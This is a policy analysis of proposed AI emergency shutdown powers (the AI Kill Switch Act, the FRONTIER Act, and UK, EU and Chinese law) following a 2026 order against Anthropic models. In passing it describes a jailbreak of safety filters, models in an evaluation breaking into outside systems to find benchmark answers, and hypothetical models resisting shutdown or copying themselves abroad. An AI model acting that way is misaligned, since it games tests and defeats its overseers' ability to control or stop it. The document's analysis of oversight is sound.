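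- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion. A scale like this could help officials decide when to act if people outside the companies did some of the scoring.

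It is unclear how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and might have repaired the fault after a few days of pressure without the order. The lasting commitments go well beyond the fault. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that they cover release protocols for future models, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. A temporary measure about two models therefore gave officials continuing influence over later ones, without a statute or court ruling to define that influence.

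### Potential catastrophe or crime risk

The best case for the order starts with what the model could do without its filters. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, and a public model as skilled as Mythos could let many more people attempt something similar. Several companies had warned officials, who said the developer would not pause. Officials could not wait for the voluntary framework, and Anthropic had probably broken no law that a judge could enforce. The most favourable legal reading in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) is that a government should stop a possible export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks, once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

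The case for the other reading is that officials had evidence of a fault but not of a threat. They named no group preparing an attack and no harm that had happened. Criminals mostly use hacking help for extortion and theft, which the executive order had just told prosecutors to pursue. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, a shutdown would have prevented almost nothing. In the earlier hypothetical, where the shutdown cost $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, an order that averted half the loss was worthwhile if the chance of a real threat exceeded 0.8%. If attackers could switch to other models, so that the order averted only 1% of the loss, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

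The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that an American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted users, so a jailbreak of Fable's filters was no reason to withdraw Mythos from those users. If the real worry was the South Korean company, officials could have asked Anthropic to remove it as a customer, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had already complied with such a request.

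On the published evidence, the second reading is stronger. The National Security Agency may have had secret evidence that would change this, but Lutnick justified the withdrawal by citing Anthropic's promises and a new assessment of the risk, and we can't tell from either what the original evidence was. "The only tool at hand" is a fair description of the law, since no statute allowed a short pause for every user while government experts tested the model. It is less accurate about officials' options that day, because they could have asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to try the same tasks on other public models before sending the letter. Anthropic had done a version of that check by the same evening.

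## Emergency powers over AI now being proposed

Six weeks after the commerce secretary used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give officials a power designed for taking models offline. Neither had become law by late November 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The wording of the two bills still matters because whoever writes the next version will probably start from it.

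### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill targets systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to switch their systems off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so through the director of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

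The bill covers a company that operates a covered AI system or a product built on one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The secretary must update both definitions within 90 days after the bill becomes law and every year after that.

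The revenue condition leaves out any laboratory that has a powerful model but little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that *Congress moves at tech pace* values at $32 billion, would probably not be covered until it had a product. In the computing condition, it is unclear whether "prevailing" means the price when the company trained the model or the price today. If it means today's price, a model that cost $120 million to train would no longer be covered once cloud prices fell by a little more than a sixth, even though it was just as dangerous.

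Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures that a company could apply according to how serious and immediate the risk is, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This is the most sensible part of the bill, because in a false alarm a hospital that could fall back on last year's model would lose much less than one that lost the service. But the secretary does not have to require these measures. The timetable is also in the wrong order, since the compulsory rules are due after 90 days and the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are due after 180.

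An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, and orders action proportionate to it.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must keep the model's weights and operating records, warn operators and users, and confirm that it has complied.
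3. The department verifies this through an audit, remote data or an inspection, and reports to Congress.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Keeping the weights stops a company from destroying the evidence. A company that appeals could be refused within a week, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for it to apply. The review clause also mentions only the company, so a business like Legion LegalTech, whose product stopped working in June, would have no clear route to challenge an order.

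Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more serious threat. A company is also excused for any violation caused by a "technical defect" if it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This applies to emergency orders too, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency might owe nothing for the first month.

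### Problems in the Kill Switch Act's triggers

The secretary may act only after an incident "has occurred". This limit matters less for loss of control, because three of the four triggers require no harm, so the secretary can stop a model that resists a shutdown command before it does something worse. The limit matters a great deal for misuse. If officials learned that a group was getting a model's help with a contagious weapon, the harm trigger would not be met until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. Yet the graduated measures are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, so companies would have to prepare for a danger that the government could not yet order them to act on. Adding "or is about to occur" would close this gap, but the power would then rely on officials' forecasts.

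The bill would also probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cited when they introduced it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but it sets no such condition for the other tests it exempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the models were searching for benchmark answers in an internal evaluation, which easily fits "other structured testing". The sponsors' text is dated 13 July and OpenAI disclosed the break-in the following week, so the drafters may well have written the exclusion before they knew about the case.

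Exempting tests makes sense because developers use them to provoke their models into misbehaving, and would do less of this if every success exposed them to an order. The exemption should end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

The bill doesn't define "operator", and whether a criminal's deliberate misuse meets the triggers depends on that word. A jailbroken model that writes ransomware is arguably pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend, which would make it a "loss-of-control scenario". If the criminal counts as the operator, the goal was intended and the trigger fails. But the bill elsewhere refers to an "operator or user", so an ordinary account holder is presumably only a user. On that reading, every successful jailbreak is a covered incident, however trivial. The same conduct would not be covered if the criminal had built a product on the model,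 because the criminal would then be an operator.

A court would probably resist the broad reading, because the bill's examples are systems that disobey. But the narrow reading would not cover an AI system's help with a weapon until people had died. So any reading of the loss-of-control trigger that covers the weapon also covers the fraud. The requirement that an order be proportionate would limit what the secretary could do about the fraud, but the emergency power would still apply to it.

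The bill covers ordinary crime more directly by requiring companies to be able to suspend users. A company must be able to cut off anyone whom the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Terms of service forbid much lawful conduct, such as using a model's answers to train a competing model. Companies already suspend people on these grounds, so the drafters may only have meant to describe an existing ability. But an emergency order may include any of the listed abilities, so after one genuine incident the secretary could try to have the company suspend people who had nothing to do with it, because they might break the law or the company's rules. The suspended users would hear about the order, but the bill gives them no appeal.

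Function creep usually starts this way, with a loosely drafted clause that nobody means to abuse. The clause is unnecessary for the emergency power, since companies can close accounts themselves and police can go to a judge. Congress could delete the words about the law and the terms of service.

An order under the bill also has no end date. The secretary does not have to publish it or lift it when the danger passes, and the report to Congress has no deadline. A company that missed the 60-day limit for going to court would have to rely on the department that had shut it down to lift the order.

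### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a U.S. House bill whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Most of the bill sets ongoing requirements for published plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would give the commerce secretary an emergency power over any developer that has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

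The power can be used when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nobody has been hurt. An order may restrict a model's development, release or internal use, wholly or in part. It can apply to particular users or purposes, or only until the company adds a particular safeguard. That would have allowed a much narrower order than the one in June, such as limiting the model's help with hacking while engineers repaired a filter.

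The process has two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the secretary can act without notice but must explain why in writing. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The department must also show the company the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

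Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met. If the company applies to have the order lifted, the secretary has 14 days to answer. Congress receives each order within three days, and the public sees final orders and renewals, with sensitive parts removed.

This is a much better design than the Kill Switch Act's, but it has weaknesses. Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order as long as the June order, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end before any judge had looked at the evidence and before the department had to finish its own hearing. The secretary would choose the official who runs that hearing. Renewals have no limit, so one official could in principle keep an order going for years, as presidents do with national emergencies, although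 a judge could examine each renewal.

The technical assessment is also easy to avoid. The secretary has to prepare one before making the full finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it. A secretary who publishes no methods never has to do an assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing methods. A good method to include would be the check officials skipped in June, trying the same tasks on other public models.

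Outside inspectors are a more promising source of evidence. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to their records and systems. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Officials would then have a second opinion based on inside access, and not only a competitor's report, although the developer would be paying the inspector.

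The sponsors also tried to stop officials from improvising again. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so another way. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge would have to determine the official's real reasons. A president might also claim constitutional powers over national security that Congress cannot remove.

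Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum, but anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term would probably matter more than either fine to an executive deciding whether to obey.

The two bills would treat the same events quite differently:

| Event | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A group gets a model's help with a contagious weapon; nobody is hurt yet | Only if a jailbreak counts as loss of control | Yes, if the help is not publicly available |
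| An extortionist jailbreaks a model and steals $5 million | Only if a jailbreak counts as loss of control | No |
| A released model blocks a command to shut down; no harm follows | Yes | Only if mass harm is foreseeable |
| A model escapes a test and enters another company's computers | Probably not | Only if mass harm is foreseeable |

On these cases the FRONTIER Act comes close to separating crime from catastrophe, though the literal meaning of "imminent" remains a problem. It does this partly by using one definition for reporting and another for orders. Developers must report a wide range of incidents, most of which need not involve harm, but officials may issue orders only over catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as being able to "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Jonathan Hall's warning about the definition of terrorism supports this separation.

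The main provisions in the Kill Switch Act that the FRONTIER Act lacks are a duty to build a working off switch beforehand and a way to check that the company has used it. Legislators could add both to the FRONTIER Act fairly easily.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists changes in the November update of the FRONTIER Act, including a federal minimum that state laws could exceed, a new Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses. The July text would instead have stopped states from adding their own requirements for developers on the transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The listed changes concern reporting and state law more than emergency orders.

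### Other American plans

Three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Don Beyer, one of the three, said they were still seeking advice on the text.

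"Immediate" is a better word than "imminent" as the FRONTIER Act defines it, because "immediate" plainly refers to time. "Serious" needs a definition that sets a minimum scale of harm. Without one, the phrase could cover nearly everything ordinary law already handles. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters, for example, would pose a serious danger, and an immediate one to their next victims.

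California's governor published recommendations a day earlier, including authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI points out that neither "emergency" nor "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. The state plan would also require companies to develop risk-containment protocols and outsiders to verify them, which makes a shutdown order more likely to work. The governor-elect has said he will take up the plan with the legislature in January. If both the state and the federal government acquired shutdown powers, they could disagree, and California might order a company to stop a model that Washington had just examined and left alone.

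Anthropic, which was the target of government action in June, has proposed its own version. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October the company gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. Suspicion is fair when a company drafts the limits on the power to shut it down. The criticism of the death threshold is weaker, because any trigger has to exclude something, and prosecutors and civil courts would still deal with the smaller harms.

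Dario Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Most of these measures belong to the middle tier of standing rules. The wait, for example, would apply to every developer that reached that point, whether or not anyone had found a particular danger. The power to block training would work like a licence if it meant refusing permission under published criteria. If an official could use it at short notice on secret evidence, it would need the same limits as a shutdown order.

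David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The criticism has some merit for compulsory assessments, which cost a newcomer proportionally more than a company with billions in revenue. It applies less well to the waiting period, because a delay hurts the leading company most and gives rivals time to catch up. The objection is also awkward given his defence of the June order, because an unwritten power that officials apply to one company at a time leaves even more room for favouritism than a published rule.

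### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is not specific to AI. Ministers may make temporary regulations if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and the disruption of energy, communications or health services. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can review them.

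These limits are stricter than anything in the American bills, and the trigger allows action before harm occurs. No government used the Act in its first two decades, even during the pandemic, which suggests that ministers find it hard to use or prefer laws with fewer conditions. The Act also gives officials legal authority without any technical preparation, so ministers could make a regulation against an AI model on the first day of an emergency and have nobody who knew how to carry it out.

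A narrower British proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring large data centres under cyber regulation and let a minister direct regulated organizations to take specified steps for national security. A direction to a data centre might stop a runaway copy of an AI model that an order to the model's developer would miss. It could also do a lot of harm to hospitals, shops and banks that have nothing to do with the model, since the same building may hold their records.

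The European Union already has the power to act against AI models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can evaluate the model before making a request, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a particular danger.

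The Commission's procedure is better suited to routine supervision than to emergencies. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Act sets no short deadline for any step. The test for withdrawal is whether the measure is "necessary and appropriate", which is closer to the "expedient" test that the European Court of Human Rights criticized in Britain's stop-and-search law than to a test of imminent harm. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it in the meantime. In practice, the power probably works as a threat that makes the dialogue productive.

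China handles AI incidents within its general emergency system. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Incidents fall into up to four grades, which determine whether a county, a province or the central government leads. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 mentions AI safety among the risks to watch. The Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities limit network communications in a region, with the State Council's approval, in response to a major threat to public security.

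The four phases are useful because an American-style bill that covers only the order neglects recovery, including who decides when a model can return and on what evidence. But China makes little effort to separate crime from catastrophic threats. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to restrict or suspend users who do something illegal, keep records and report to the authorities. The Kill Switch Act's clause on suspending users resembles this requirement.

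The table compares the powers that have a legal text. The SAFE AI Act outline, the California recommendations and Amodei's plan are still statements of intent.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Are crime and catastrophe kept apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred; most kinds need no harm | Homeland security secretary | No end date | Secretary within five days, then an appeals court | Poorly |
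| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then a court once the order is final | Mostly |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Ministers | Seven days without Parliament's approval, 30 with it | Parliament and the courts | Mostly |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No end date | EU courts | Partly, because it covers only general-purpose models |
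| China's emergency system | A sudden incident, graded by severity | Local or central government | Until officials judge the danger over | Ordinary administrative complaints and lawsuits | No |

None of the five requires the government to compensate customers who lose a service because of a mistaken order. This matters most for the Kill Switch Act and Article 93, where such an order could continue indefinitely.

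### What a shutdown order cannot reach

An order to stop an AI system works only if whoever controls the system obeys it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people have copies and 99.9% of them delete theirs on the day of the order, 100 copies remain. The people who kept them are presumably those least inclined to cooperate, and any of them can make more copies.

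Neither House bill solves this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers versions that anyone makes by modifying the model's weights, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloads and retrains the weights is in none of those groups, so an order can formally cover a model without binding most of the people running it.

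The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A company that both sells hosted access and publishes its weights could not do that for the published model, so it would have to stop publishing large models or break the rule. That amounts to a ban on open release by the biggest companies, though the bill contains no explicit ban. A developer that only published weights and sold no hosted service would apparently not be covered. Although some people would welcome a ban, Congress ought to debate it openly, because open weights let independent researchers examine a model and let small firms run one without depending on a supplier.

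Limits on computing power help less than one might hope, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre but running one doesn't. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes if a user compresses each to half a byte. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, and rents for tens of dollars an hour. A cloud company could hardly tell a customer running the model this way from thousands of others.

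An order against an open-weight model therefore needs to come before the model's release to be useful. The FRONTIER Act could allow this, because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, and an order may also cover a model still in development. A developer could help by offering hosted access for a few months before publishing the weights, so that testers and criminals reveal what the model can do while it can still be withdrawn.

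After release, governments can still do several things, none of them quick or complete:

- ask the websites that distribute the model to remove it, which slows new downloads;
- ask the companies that sell access to it to stop, which cuts off users who can't run it themselves;
- tell the people who defend the likely targets exactly what the model can do, so that they can repair the weaknesses first;
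- use warrants and arrests against the particular group that threatens to misuse it.

The third measure is probably the most valuable. If an open model proved good at breaking into one make of hospital equipment, warning every hospital and getting a fix from the manufacturer would protect more people than a legal order against the model. For a biological danger, the equivalents are DNA screening and early vaccine work. This is mostly the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, done quickly. The fourth measure shows that criminal law still has a role in a catastrophe, sometimes the larger one, because stopping the person using the model may be the only option left.

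Governments would also struggle to shut down AI systems run from abroad, because they cannot compel a foreign operator to switch a system off. The June order worked worldwide only because Anthropic is an American company. A British order against an American model could cut off users in Britain, but the model would keep working everywhere else. The US government would have the same difficulty with a Chinese model. It could have internet providers block the service, but users can evade a block with a virtual private network. It could also impose sanctions, but these take effect slowly.

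The remaining option is to ask the other government, which works better if officials have arranged it beforehand. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. This is a good model for AI emergencies, but China and Russia have not joined the convention. Asking Beijing to stop a model would also require the requesting government to reveal how it knew about the danger. If the threat endangered both countries, as a contagious weapon would, both governments would at least have an interest in answering such a request.

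In the hardest case, which combines both difficulties, a model has copied itself to rented computers in several countries and its developer has already shut down the original. An order to the developer would achieve nothing more. The companies that own the computers could act, but neither House bill clearly covers them. A cloud company renting out servers is not the developer, has probably earned nothing from the model and is not acting together with anyone who has. Most would surely help once they believed the request was real, but a legislature that wanted to be able to compel them would need a separate power over computing providers. That power should cover only named machines and last only a few days. Providers should also have a way to confirm that an order is real, since an attacker could use a forged one to shut down other people's computers.
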